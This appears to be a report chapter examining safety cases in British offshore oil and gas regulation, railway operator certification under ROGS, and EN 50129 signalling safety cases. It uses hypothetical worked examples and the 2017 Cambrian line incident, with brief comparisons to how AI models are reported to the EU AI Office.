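### What the safety case must demonstrate

Regulation 16 contains the main test. A safety case must include enough detail to demonstrate that:

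- the management system is adequate to ensure that the duty holder complies with safety law and manages its contractors satisfactorily;
- the duty holder has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

The law also sets the acceptance criteria. The duty holder must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", the British name for the Directive's test of gross disproportion. According to Barrell, the duty holder must prove that it has done so.

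The demonstration about management is hard to make. A company can prove that a fire wall will last an hour by testing a sample, but no similar test shows that its managers will keep paying for maintenance. The best evidence is probably the company's record, such as how much maintenance is overdue and what it did after earlier audits found problems. Auditors may be employees if they are independent enough of the management system to assess it objectively. Barrell expected auditors to question the company's standards as well as whether people followed them.

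The owner of a mobile rig must also identify, in its safety case, the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform. If the rig can drill very high-pressure wells, the owner has to cover them even if the current customer only wants simple ones. A production platform stays in one place and does much the same work for years, but a rig moves between customers, and nobody knows at the start what work they will want.

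### Submission and acceptance

The operator of a new production platform has to involve the authority long before the safety case is ready. Some changes, such as moving the sleeping quarters away from the gas compressors, cost little during design but may be impossible after construction. Regulation 15 requires the operator to send a *design notification* that describes the chosen design, summarises the alternatives and explains how it chose between them. The authority has up to three months to raise concerns, and the operator must send the notification early enough to take account of them in the design. The operator later explains in the safety case how far it did so.

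Under regulation 17, the operator must send the safety case at least six months before the platform starts operating. For mobile rigs and other installations that do not produce oil or gas, regulation 18 requires the owner to send it at least three months before moving the installation into place. The authority can agree to shorter periods. In both cases, the installation may not operate until the authority has accepted the safety case. By contrast, an AI company can send its Model Report to the AI Office on launch day.

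An operator can write one safety case for several production platforms if the authority approves this in writing. This might suit three small gas platforms with the same design and crew, for example. Companies that operate different platforms can also share a case, but each must include its own policy and describe its own management system. There is no similar provision for mobile rigs. In the 1990s one manager complained to HSE's researchers about having to write separate cases for installations of identical design.

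### Verification

Regulation 9 requires an operator to list a production platform's *safety and environmental-critical elements* before it finishes designing the platform. These are the parts whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, and the parts that exist to prevent one or limit its effects. They can include computer programs. The operator then sets up a scheme for an independent verifier to examine the listed parts.

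The verifier comments on the list and helps to draw up the scheme, and the operator must record any reservations the verifier has. This matters because a part missing from the list might never be independently examined. The verifier cannot examine anything they have been responsible for, and must be sufficiently independent of the management that was responsible for it.

The operator chooses the verifier, though, and the verifier reports to the operator. If a verifier finds a faulty valve, the operator has to take appropriate action and keep a note of it, but the regulations on verification do not require the verifier to tell HSE. To find out, HSE would have to see the records or inspect the valve. A verifier might also be slow to criticise a customer it wants to keep. The independence requirement reduces this problem but does not remove it.

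### After acceptance

Regulation 28 requires the duty holder to follow any procedures described in the safety case that may affect people's health and safety or the environment. An operator whose safety case says it tests the pumps every week therefore commits an offence if it stops. The duty holder has a defence if following a procedure would have been against the interests of safety and there was no time to revise the case.

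The duty holder must thoroughly review the case at least every five years, counting from its first acceptance, and send the authority a summary of each review. It must also revise the case when appropriate, including whenever the installation changes materially. The authority must accept any revision that materially changes the case before it takes effect, but smaller revisions do not need acceptance. In practice, the duty holder is the first to judge whether a change is material, so it might treat an important change as a small one and avoid scrutiny, at least until an inspector noticed.

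The authority can also, on its own initiative, direct the duty holder to review or revise the case, and it must explain why it thinks each revision is necessary. If it does not accept the revisions it asked for, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. Under regulation 26, it can prohibit operation if it considers the measures against a major accident insufficient. Duty holders can appeal some of the authority's decisions to the Secretary of State.

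### A worked example: adding a gas-compression module

Suppose a production platform with a crew of 80 has been operating since March 2024, just after the authority accepted its safety case. The pressure in the gas field is falling, so the operator decides to add a module that compresses the gas before it goes ashore. A crane vessel will lift the module into place on 1 July 2027, and the operator wants to start it on 1 September.

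The work begins with the management system. Following its procedure for managing change, the operator asks engineers, maintenance staff and safety representatives to look for new hazards in autumn 2026. They find three serious problems:

- The worst fire in the existing safety case needs 1,500 cubic metres of water an hour, and the pumps can deliver 1,800. A fire in the module would need another 500. If both areas burned at once, the pumps would be 200 short.
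- The module will need 60 hours of safety-critical maintenance a week, and the maintenance team has no spare time.
- The crane will lift the module over pipes that contain gas.

The operator decides to put a fire wall between the module and the neighbouring area, so that a fire will not spread between them. It will also hire two more technicians and empty the pipes before the lift. It then considers a third fire pump. Under the legal test, it must install the pump unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk. The operator concludes that the cost would be grossly disproportionate, because the wall leaves little risk for the pump to reduce.

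That conclusion depends on the wall, so the operator adds it to the list of safety-critical elements, along with the module's gas detectors, shutdown valves and control software. Regulation 10 requires the operator to refer the change to the verifier. In January 2027 the verifier examines the drawings and points out that electrical cables will pass through the wall and that the design does not specify fire-resistant seals around them. Fire could spread through the gaps, and both areas would then need water. The operator adds the seals and records what it did.

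The operator revises the safety case to cover lifting the module and running it. It updates the drawings and the fire analysis, and checks that the lifeboats and the temporary refuge have room for 82 people. It also has to demonstrate again that its management is adequate for this platform. The company's maintenance procedure has not changed, but it would no longer work here without the two technicians, and a reader could not learn this from the company-level documents alone.

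The revisions must take effect before the lift, so the operator sends the marked-up safety case to the authority by 1 April 2027, three months beforehand. This may be the first time the authority formally hears about the module, because design notifications are only for platforms that are new, being relocated or converted from another use. A sensible operator would have talked to HSE in the autumn, when it could still have moved the module to the other end of the platform.

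In May the authority asks for evidence that the wall would survive an explosion in the module as well as a fire. This matters because if an explosion knocked the wall down, the fire would spread and the pumps would be too small after all. The operator calculates that the wall would fail in the strongest credible explosion, so it strengthens the wall and sends the new calculations. The authority accepts the revised case on 20 June. If the authority had needed until August, the operator would have had to postpone the lift.

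The verifier examines the wall and its seals after installation and tests the gas detectors before the module starts. From then on, the operator must follow the procedures in the revised case, including those for maintaining the module. If it wanted to do without the two technicians a year later, it would have to revise the case again and explain who would do their work. The acceptance in June does not restart the five-year period, so the operator still has to review the whole safety case by March 2029.

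### Evidence from the first years

HSE studied the effects of the 1992 regulations before the deadline for accepting every safety case had passed. Its 1995 evaluation combined two studies of its own records with three by researchers from Aberdeen University, who surveyed managers and workers and examined costs.

HSE compared the risk of death before and after each company's planned improvements, using 13 safety cases that contained enough figures. About 2,250 people worked on these installations. The companies' calculations implied about four deaths a year among them before the improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70 per cent. For an average worker, the yearly risk would fall from roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 1,900.

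These figures are predictions by the companies and their contractors, not observed falls in deaths, and some of the work had not yet been done. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. HSE warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, and it had not formally tested whether the 13 installations were typical. The study is decent evidence that companies had found large risks they could reduce, but much weaker evidence about how many of those reductions would have happened without safety cases.

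In the survey of managers, the researchers tried to separate the causes. They interviewed 78 people in early 1995, at 16 oil and gas companies, five drilling companies and four contractors. Nine of the 21 oil and drilling companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was the Cullen report. That report had recommended safety cases, so some of those companies may have been preparing for the regulations. Managers generally thought changes in attitudes, procedures and management had done more for safety than changes to equipment.

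HSE's assessments also led to specific changes. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent companies 13 notes about problems they had to solve before it could accept a case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to add heat protection to the route to the lifeboats. One owner withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. The cost of major changes ranged from about £10,000 to £8 million.

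In a limited sample of cases, about 10 per cent of the notes led to tangible safety improvements. About 45 per cent led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45 per cent led it to supply more information. It is hard to say whether this is a good result. A clarification might show that an argument was sound all along, and HSE pointed out that companies may have fixed many problems beforehand because they knew HSE would read the case. That effect could be large, but the study did not measure it.

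Only about 15 per cent of the notes in the sample concerned management systems, compared with 45 per cent for engineering and 40 per cent for the analysis of hazards and risks. This is surprising, since Barrell had called the safety management system "the heart of the Safety Case". Companies may have managed safety better than they designed platforms, but it is also much easier to find a mistake in a calculation than in a description of who is responsible for what, and staff can ignore a management system that looks fine on paper. HSE planned to check on board how the systems worked in practice, and its list of common inspection subjects included whether companies' internal audits worked.

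The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the regulations had cost the industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion by the end of 1995. This was near the bottom of the range HSE's economists expected, although companies found it hard to separate these costs from other spending after Piper Alpha. Most of the expected benefits were still to come.

### Do safety cases become paperwork?

Many managers in the survey found the process too bureaucratic, and some people in the industry thought it had produced a great deal of paperwork with no real improvement in safety. Offshore staff had more procedures to document, and drilling companies complained that the regulations were really about large production platforms.

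The most serious version of the complaint is that the people who write a safety case may not be the people who need to understand it. Most companies had hired contractors to calculate the risks, often because they lacked the expertise themselves. A contractor can produce an excellent analysis of the fire wall and then leave, and the platform's manager may never learn that the pumps are too small to cope if the wall fails. In the workers' survey, more than one in five of the 1,102 respondents believed that HSE wrote the safety cases. Managers also told the researchers that they found it difficult to turn such a technical document into something useful to the crew.

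Before the regulations took effect, Barrell had replied that the effort of preparing a case is one of the main reasons for having one. It forces managers to work out what could go wrong on their installation and whether they have done enough about it. Some of the managers in the survey agreed, and one said that the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles". Many companies had also begun to do more of the risk analysis themselves, partly because their own specialists would still be there to answer questions afterwards.

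This is a good defence of a platform's first safety case, but it is less convincing for the third or fourth review, when the company can copy most of the old text and the engineers who did the original thinking have left. Thompson and Taylor, two safety consultants, were still asking in 2018 how to make safety cases more relevant. An inspector can find out most directly whether a safety case has become paperwork by taking it on board and comparing it with the platform. If it lists weekly fire pump tests by the crew, the inspector can ask to see the record of last week's test.

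## Railway operators in Britain: from safety cases to certified management systems

On Britain's railways, the regulator must formally approve a mainline train company's management system before the company can operate. Offshore, the authority judges a company's management only as part of its decision about a particular installation. The railway arrangement dates from 2006. For the twelve years before that, train companies had to write safety cases.

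### Railtrack as the judge of its customers

When the government began to privatise the railways in 1994, it split British Rail into separate companies. Railtrack took over the track and signals, and other companies ran the trains. A safe journey now depended on several companies, because one company's drivers relied on signals that another maintained.

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* made Railtrack check the other operators' safety cases. Railtrack wrote its own safety case, which needed HSE's acceptance. Each train company then wrote one, which needed Railtrack's acceptance at least 28 days before the company's trains started running. In slides from December 2000, Railtrack called this a "safety case cascade" and described it as unique. HSE kept some control, since Railtrack's safety case had to include the criteria it would use to judge the others. A train company whose safety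 case Railtrack rejected could appeal to the Secretary of State.

HSE and Railtrack applied different tests to a train company's safety case. HSE had to be "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it", while Railtrack only had to be satisfied that the company's arrangements would let Railtrack meet its own safety duties. Railtrack would need to know how drivers reported a broken rail, for example, because its signallers would have to stop other trains, but it had much less reason to ask how the company prevented burns in dining-car kitchens.

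Railtrack also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because train companies paid to use its track. If it refused a company's safety case, it would lose that income, at least for a while. The risk of an accident gave it a reason to refuse weak safety cases, but an accident might never happen, whereas the lost income was certain and immediate.

### Ladbroke Grove and the move to the regulator

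On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, near London's Paddington station, and collided with an express, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into this crash. He criticised the train company's training of its driver and Railtrack's failure to deal with earlier incidents at the same signal.

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* took the power to accept safety cases away from Railtrack and gave it to HSE. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, had recommended the transfer in 2000, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002). The crash may well have influenced the Commission, but the inquiry's findings cannot have caused the transfer, because ministers made the regulations on 2 October 2000 and Lord Cullen did not report until 2001.

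Lord Cullen came to the same view. According to the law firm Thompsons, he recommended that the railway inspectorate, then part of HSE, approve train companies' safety cases. His first report also led the Commission to recommend a smaller change, to clarify that safety cases must cover passengers escaping from a train by themselves as well as organised evacuations.

The new regulations took effect on 31 December 2000. Railtrack still examined each train company's safety case and made a recommendation, but HSE could disagree with it. Railtrack also had to hire an independent body to assess each case, and to audit its own management system and those of the train companies at least once a year. If Railtrack knew that a company was departing from its safety case in a way likely to increase the risk of serious injury, it had to tell HSE within seven days.

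### What the safety cases contained

The 1994 regulations listed 17 items for a safety case. A few identified the company, described its operation and equipment, or reported the main findings of its risk assessment. Most of the rest concerned how the company was run, including its safety policy, staff competence, management of contractors, emergency procedures and audits. The 2000 regulations required more information about risk, such as the methods and assumptions behind the company's calculations, but kept the same emphasis on management.

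Railway safety cases had to demonstrate that the company's management system was adequate to ensure that it complied with safety law, and HSE could reject a poor demonstration. The argument was mostly about the company. An offshore safety case covers one platform, so an engineer can compare its fire pumps with the worst credible fire there. A train company might run several types of train over hundreds of miles of somebody else's track, all covered by one safety case. That would leave little room to discuss any particular junction, so the safety case would mainly describe how the company finds and controls risks wherever they arise.

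The government saw these safety cases in much the same way. The impact assessment attached to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) explains that the old regulations required companies to "describe and follow" a safety management system. The European law that replaced them required companies to establish one.

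### Why the government replaced them

The main reason was a 2004 European directive on railway safety, which required every member state to certify train companies' management systems, partly so that companies could run trains across borders more easily. When it implemented the directive, the British government also took the opportunity to replace three sets of safety regulations with one.

The Department for Transport also expected certification to be quicker and less bureaucratic, which would save companies money because they paid for the regulator's assessments. The department hoped to cut the number of companies that needed formal permission by perhaps 25 per cent, mostly by leaving out maintenance contractors. It wanted inspectors to spend less time reading safety cases and more time checking "on the ground" whether companies were controlling their risks.

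The department described the old and new systems as "broadly comparable in intention and effect" and did not expect a sudden improvement in safety. It did not argue that safety cases had failed. It estimated that over ten years a typical train company might save up to £81,000 or pay up to £50,000 more, but it could not estimate how many accidents the extra inspections would prevent. For these reasons, and because Britain would have had to switch anyway, the change is weak evidence that certificates work better than safety cases.

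### Certificates under ROGS

*The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, usually known as ROGS, set out the new rules. Under regulation 3, a company may run trains on the mainline railway only if it has a safety management system that meets the legal requirements, maintains that system, and holds a current safety certificate. A company that fails to maintain its system is therefore breaking the law even while its certificate is valid. Companies that manage track or stations need an equivalent document, a safety authorisation. Tramways, and other systems off the mainline with speed limits of 40 kilometres an hour or less, need a safety management system but no certificate.

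Regulation 5 requires the management system to control every category of risk from the company's operation, including risks from contractors and from the supply of maintenance and materials. The system must also take reasonable account of risks that other people create, and the company must document every part of the system. Schedule 1 lists the system's elements, which include staff training, emergency plans, procedures for meeting safety rules and standards, and a way of continually improving the system. Companies adapt these elements to the size and nature of their operation.

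Two companies can meet some of the requirements jointly. For instance, the risk that a driver passes a red signal depends both on how the train company trains its drivers and on where Network Rail, which took over from Railtrack in 2002, puts its signals.

Under regulation 7, a company applies for a certificate to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), whose predecessor took over railway safety from HSE in April 2006. ORR has four months to decide and must give reasons either way. Before it issues a mainline certificate, it must accept that the company has provided enough evidence of its management system (Part A of the certificate) and of its provisions for operating safely on the particular network (Part B). The certificate specifies the type and extent of the operation and lasts at most five years.

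Under regulation 8, a company that wants to change the type or extent of its operation substantially must first obtain an amended certificate. It must notify ORR of other major changes to its arrangements but does not need ORR's agreement, whereas the old regulations required HSE's acceptance before any material revision to a safety case. That acceptance had no expiry date, and HSE could not revoke it. A certificate does expire, and ORR must revoke it if the company no longer meets the conditions on which ORR issued it.

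Companies with mainline certificates or authorisations must also send ORR an annual report on their safety performance, including accident data in a standard form. Regulation 22 requires all railway companies to cooperate on safety. During the consultation, Network Rail objected that train companies would no longer have to comply with its safety case. The Department for Transport answered that the European directive treats companies as equal partners in a shared system. The infrastructure company no longer judges the train companies' safety, and its own management system must now let them operate in the way ORR has accepted.

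The EU has since replaced the 2004 directive with Directive (EU) 2016/798, which combines the two parts into a single safety certificate. A company that runs trains in several member states applies to the EU Agency for Railways, while a company that runs them in only one can apply to either the Agency or the national authority. The certificate still depends on the company's safety management system and lasts for up to five years. ROGS keeps the older two-part certificate.

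### What the regulator checks, and when

According to ORR's *A Guide to ROGS* (2022), applicants must describe how their management system allows them to run trains safely, and ORR checks whether the system is effective and fit for purpose. As offshore, the regulator can tell from the documents whether a plan for training drivers is sensible, but not whether managers will follow it.

ORR leaves that question to inspection. According to the Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016), ORR can usually get a company to fix a problem without formal enforcement. If it has to, it can order the company to comply by a set date, prohibit a dangerous practice, prosecute, or revoke the certificate.

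A regulator can therefore formally approve a company-level document, which the AI Office does not do for a developer's Framework. ORR accepts only that the company is able to manage risk, and particular trains and signals go through separate processes. The name of a document can also be misleading. Before 2006 a train company submitted a "safety case", and afterwards it submitted an application for a certificate, but both mainly described its management system. Somebody who assumed that every safety case resembles the offshore kind would overestimate the change.

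### A worked example: carrying aviation fuel

Suppose a freight company has held a certificate since March 2024 to carry containers and building materials, but not dangerous goods. An airport asks it to bring aviation fuel from a port on six trains a week, starting on 1 September 2027. Flammable fuel is a new type of traffic with new risks, so carrying it is a substantial change, and the company needs an amended certificate before it runs the first fuel train. Adding one container train a week would hardly count as a substantial change.

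ROGS requires the company to assess the risks and put the necessary controls in place. In autumn 2026 its managers find three problems:

- None of the 24 drivers who will work on the route knows what to do if a tank wagon leaks.
- The contractor that maintains the company's wagons has no experience with tank wagons.
- The emergency plan tells drivers to walk back along the train after an unexpected stop to find the cause, which could take them straight into a cloud of fuel vapour.

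The company arranges a course for the drivers and hires a second contractor. It rewrites the emergency plan with Network Rail, whose signallers would have to keep other trains away from a leak.

On 1 March 2027 the company applies to ORR. It describes the proposed change and updates the information it sent with its original application, saying which part of the certificate each item concerns. It also sends the application to Network Rail and other affected companies, which have 28 days to comment. ORR notices that the company has not explained how it will check the new contractor's work. The company sends a schedule of audits on 29 March. ORR must decide within four months of receiving all the relevant information, so its deadline is 29 July. It issues the amended certificate on 20 July. If the company had applied in June, it might not have had an answer by September.

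When the offshore operator in the previous section added its gas module, the authority asked whether one particular wall would survive an explosion. Here, ORR asks more generally whether the company can find and control the risks of carrying fuel. It does not require a separate safety case for the route between the port and the airport.

In November an inspector visits the depot and asks for the drivers' training records. All 24 of the original drivers have taken the course, but three others joined in October and have driven fuel trains without it. ORR was right to issue the certificate on the evidence it had, because the training plan was good. The company has stopped following the plan for new staff, and nobody could have discovered this from the application.

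A year later the company decides to replace the new contractor with a cheaper one. The company still carries the same fuel on the same route, so it probably does not need another amended certificate. It must notify ORR if the change is important enough, but it does not have to wait for an answer. ORR might not look closely at the cheaper contractor until its next inspection.

### The official review

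ROGS requires the government to review the regulations every five years. The Department for Transport's 2016 review concluded that they were working well and needed only minor changes. The review relied heavily on *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2010), an evaluation that the regulator had commissioned from the consultants GL Noble Denton. The consultants surveyed the industry four times between 2007 and 2009 and received between 23 and 28 replies each time. They found that ROGS had achieved most of its objectives or was on the way to doing so, except in the management of fatigue among staff who do safety-critical work.

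ORR updated the evidence with a survey in 2015. It emailed about 600 people at 426 organisations and received 56 replies. Of those who replied, 71 per cent agreed that ROGS was working well, and 22 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. About 59 per cent wanted to keep the regulations exactly as they were, and 2 per cent wanted to abolish them without a replacement.

Most of the dissent came from small or slow railways. About 10 per cent of respondents, mainly light railways and operators that run below 40 kilometres an hour, reported unintended effects, including higher costs and more paperwork. The Department for Transport replied that the effect was not unintended, because it had predicted a small rise in costs for many of these operators. That is true, but it does not show that the paperwork was worth the cost. Four of the 16 respondents from businesses with 50 or fewer employees thought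 that ROGS had affected small companies disproportionately. One complaint was that the rules are hard to follow when managers also do hands-on work.

Only 49 of the roughly 338 companies and other bodies with duties under ROGS took part in the survey, and people who felt strongly about ROGS may have been more likely to answer. Nearly all the replies came from these bodies, with one from a trade union and none from passenger groups. The results are reasonable evidence that companies find the system workable, but much weaker evidence that certification stops badly managed companies from running trains, because a company that got its certificate too easily would have no reason to complain.

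## Railway signalling and other technical systems: where the safety case survived

ORR's certificate covers how a railway company manages risk, but a well-managed company can still install a signalling computer with a dangerous software fault. The railways therefore kept the safety case for such technical systems. According to ORR's *Managing safety when investing in the rail network*, anyone who makes a significant change to the mainline railway must also have an independent assessor examine the risk assessment for that change.

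Offshore, one duty holder is responsible for both the management system and the safety case. On the railways, the supplier of a signalling system often writes much of that system's safety case, while the company that runs the railway has the management system. The supplier understands the software but may not know every railway that will buy it, much as an AI developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The railway company knows its track and staff but may not understand the software, so each company depends on information from the other.

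### The safety case in EN 50129

Railway signalling has its own family of European standards. EN 50126 sets out how to manage safety over a system's whole life and how to specify the safety it needs, while EN 50128 covers software. EN 50129 covers the approval of individual electronic systems and prescribes the safety case, which has six parts:

- The *system definition* identifies the exact version of the system, its functions and its boundaries.
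- The *quality management report* gives evidence that the supplier controlled its work, for example by reviewing every change to the code.
- The *safety management report* explains how the supplier looked for hazards, set safety requirements and checked that the system met them.
- The *technical safety report* contains the engineering argument, including why the system stays safe when a component fails.
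- The part on *related safety cases* covers other systems that this one relies on.
- The *conclusion* states that the system is safe enough, subject to any conditions.

The reports on quality and safety management describe how people worked, so the unit-level document includes a good deal about an organisation. Software faults come from mistakes in the specification or the code rather than from wear, and they may stay hidden until an unusual combination of events occurs. Engineers cannot test every combination in complex software, so they also need these reports as evidence that the supplier worked in a way that makes mistakes rare.

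*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains the three kinds of safety case in EN 50129. A *generic product safety case* covers a reusable product, such as an axle counter, which detects trains by counting their wheels into and out of a section of track. A *generic application safety case* covers a combination of products for one type of use, such as axle counters and a controller for level crossings on single-track lines. A *specific application safety case* covers one installation, such as the crossing outside a particular village, and has separate parts for the design and for the equipment as installed.

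If a railway buys 200 identical axle counters, the supplier can argue once that the counter works, and each installation's safety case can refer to that argument. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in the product's safety case can then affect all 200 installations.

### Conditions for whoever installs the product

A supplier can show only that a product is safe when people use it in certain ways. EN 50129 calls these conditions of use *safety-related application conditions*, and the supplier lists them in the technical safety report. For an axle counter, one condition might be that staff check the track is empty before they reset the count. If they reset it with a train there, the counter will show the track as empty, and the signaller may send another train into the first.

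The engineers who build the level-crossing system must deal with every condition in the axle counter's safety case. They can meet some through their design, for example by adding a lock that prevents a reset until somebody confirms that the track is empty. They pass on the rest as conditions of their own, and some eventually reach the railway company, which has to put them into its procedures and training. The supplier's argument about the product then depends on the railway company's management system, which the supplier does not control.

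A condition can easily get lost between the supplier and the staff who must follow it. The supplier may write it in terms only a software engineer would understand, or the railway may file the safety case without telling the people who reset the counters about the condition.

### The common safety method

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out a *common safety method*, a procedure for assessing the risks of a change to the railway. Britain kept the regulation, with amendments, after leaving the EU. The method covers technical, operational and organisational changes, and an EN 50129 safety case can supply much of the evidence for a technical change.

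The *proposer*, usually the railway company that wants to make the change, first asks whether it could affect safety. If so, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, and considers six things:

- the worst credible result of a failure;
- how new the change is to the industry and to the company;
- how complex it is;
- whether the company can monitor the change and intervene;
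- whether it can go back to the old system;
- how the change adds up with other recent changes that the company judged not to be significant.

Without the last criterion, a company could avoid a full assessment by dividing a large change into small ones. The regulation gives no scores or thresholds, so two competent companies might judge the same update differently. ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) gives replacing fixed trackside signals with in-cab signalling as a clear example of a significant change. The proposer must assess the new equipment and the new operating rules together.

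If the change is significant, the proposer identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable in one or more of three ways.

A **code of practice** here is a written set of rules for controlling particular hazards, such as a technical standard, and is unrelated to the EU's AI Code. If the railway industry widely recognises the code and it covers the hazard, the proposer can follow it and treat the risk as acceptable without further analysis.

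The proposer can compare the new system with a reference system, meaning a similar one that has already proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. The two must have similar functions, interfaces, and operational and environmental conditions. Where they differ, the proposer must show that the new system is at least as safe. The AI Code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models follows much the same logic.

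**Explicit estimation.** If neither of these covers a hazard, the proposer estimates the risk directly. For electronic systems whose failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths, the regulation sets a target of no more than one such failure in a billion operating hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous running. Nobody can confirm that figure by running the system. Calculations can cover random component failures, but the regulation also requires suitable safety and quality processes to control design mistakes.

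The proposer keeps a *hazard record*, which lists every hazard, the measures and assumptions that control it, and the organisation responsible. If one company passes a hazard to another, the hazard counts as controlled only when the second company has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution, so sending a manual that contains a warning is not enough. Once the system is running, the railway company maintains the hazard record as part of its safety management system.

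An *assessment body* independently examines how the proposer applied the method and the results. It can be part of the proposer's own company if it is competent and independent enough. It cannot tell the proposer which of the three ways to use. The proposer may reject the body's conclusions but must explain why in writing. The proposer then declares that it has controlled all the identified risks to an acceptable level.

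Some new trains and signalling systems also need the safety authority's authorisation before use. Under the EU text, the authority must accept the proposer's declaration when deciding, and may demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This gives it less freedom to question a safety case than the offshore authority has. BSI's *EN 50129* notes that the standard does not define an approval process for safety authorities.

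### A worked example: a software update at a junction

Suppose a company controls a busy junction with an *interlocking*, equipment that stops signallers from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. The company has used version 4 of the interlocking's software since 2019. After a train passes, the software waits ten seconds before it lets the points (the movable rails) switch for the next train.

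In January 2027 the supplier offers version 5. It cuts the wait to two seconds, so that more trains can use the junction, and fixes a security weakness that might let an intruder reach the software through the maintenance link.

The company applies the significance test. In the worst credible failure, the points would move under a train and derail it. The short wait is new to the company. Two earlier updates changed nearby parts of the code, and the company judged neither significant. On the other hand, the interlocking records every movement of the points, and engineers could reinstall version 4 in one night, though this would bring back the security weakness. The company decides that the update is significant and appoints an assessment body in February.

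For most hazards, the company uses version 4, at the same junction, as the reference system. Version 5 has the same functions and connections and handles the same trains, so the company mainly has to show that the new code still performs those functions correctly. It needs a separate argument for the shorter wait.

The supplier suggests a different reference system for this, a foreign railway that has used the two-second wait since 2025 without an accident. But that railway detects trains with axle counters. This junction uses track circuits, which detect a train because its wheels connect the two rails electrically. Rust and leaves can interrupt the connection, so a train may briefly go undetected.

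The supplier's revised product safety case sets the condition that the detection equipment must never lose a train for more than one second. According to the junction's records, track circuits lost trains four times last winter, once for three seconds. The old wait was long enough to prevent an accident, but the new one would not have been. The company therefore cannot use the foreign railway as its reference system for this hazard, despite that railway's good record.

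The company orders axle counters, which will arrive in September. Until then, it plans to install version 5 with the wait set to ten seconds, which would at least fix the security weakness. In April the assessment body asks whether the software keeps that setting after a restart. The company tests it and finds that the software goes back to two seconds, the supplier's default. The supplier corrects this in version 5.1, revises its product safety case and repeats the tests.

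The company then revises the specific application safety case for the junction to identify version 5.1, add the test results and explain why the ten-second wait meets the supplier's condition for now. In the hazard record, it makes the signalling maintenance manager responsible for keeping the setting until the axle counters are in use. The assessment body reports on 24 May, the company signs its declaration on 28 May, and engineers install the update on 6 June. The company will have to assess the change to two seconds again in September, although it can reuse much of the work.

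### The Cambrian line

An incident in Wales in October 2017 shows how this kind of reasoning can fail. Since 2011 the Cambrian lines had been the British pilot for a European signalling system that sends instructions to a screen in the driver's cab. Signallers typed temporary speed limits into a computer system called GEST. GEST passed them to another computer, the radio block centre, which sent them to the trains.

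Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted automatically. Restarting erased its temporary speed limits, so GEST was supposed to send them again. GEST had developed a fault, probably because of a corrupted database, and sent nothing. The signallers compared their screen with a printed list, as their procedure required. The screen still showed the limits from before the restart, so they let the trains run.

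Four trains travelled over the line the next morning without the speed limits. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was there to give people at a level crossing enough time to see an approaching train. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported that his display was wrong.

RAIB found a weakness in the design. Signalling engineers grade safety functions by *safety integrity level*, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The speed limits needed level 4, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST to level 2 and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. That could work only if the screen received its information independently of the part of GEST that sent out the limits. But both depended on the same piece of software, so a single failure stopped the limits from reaching the trains and hid the problem from the signallers.

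### What was wrong with the safety evidence

GEST had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo had adapted GEST from a version for a French high-speed line, where SNCF, the French national railway, had not asked for such a case. The supplier later told RAIB that producing one would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB concluded that the documents Ansaldo offered were not an adequate substitute.

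One of these documents stated that the French version met its safety requirements and that the Welsh modifications preserved its level of safety. It did not mention that the French design was unfinished. The French project later changed its radio block centre to retain speed limits through a restart, mainly so that its track maintenance staff would not have to confirm them each time. The change also removed the danger in France, but the Welsh system stayed as it was.

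Regulation 402/2013 postdates the design of the Cambrian system, so the incident does not test it. Still, the argument was essentially a comparison with a reference system, and it would have failed the present rule that a reference system must already be proven in use. Checking the differences between the two versions was not enough, because the supplier's engineers had not noticed a weakness that both originally shared.

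The evidence for the application was also weak. GEST was part of the generic application safety case for the control centre, and the supplier had recognised in its hazard analysis that the signallers' screen must always match the data in the radio block centre. But there was no written requirement for the information to travel by separate routes. The programmers in Spain, who worked from requirements written in France, probably did not know that the separation mattered. The test meant to check the screen did not cover a failure of the shared software, and Ansaldo could not produce a theoretical analysis of such a failure.

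The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the gap. It raised an objection in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo sent it SNCF's comments on a document about the whole French signalling system. These included five issues about GEST, all of which the French project had closed. Lloyd's Register Rail then closed its objection. If it had kept the objection open, Network Rail's review panel might have asked for more evidence.

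Network Rail, the client, reviewed and accepted the documents without noticing the missing requirement, the reliance on an unfinished French design or the absence of a normal product safety case. It had hired people with experience of similar projects and set up expert review groups, but had not asked those groups or the assessor to examine GEST's requirements critically. RAIB thought Network Rail probably lacked the experience to do this itself.

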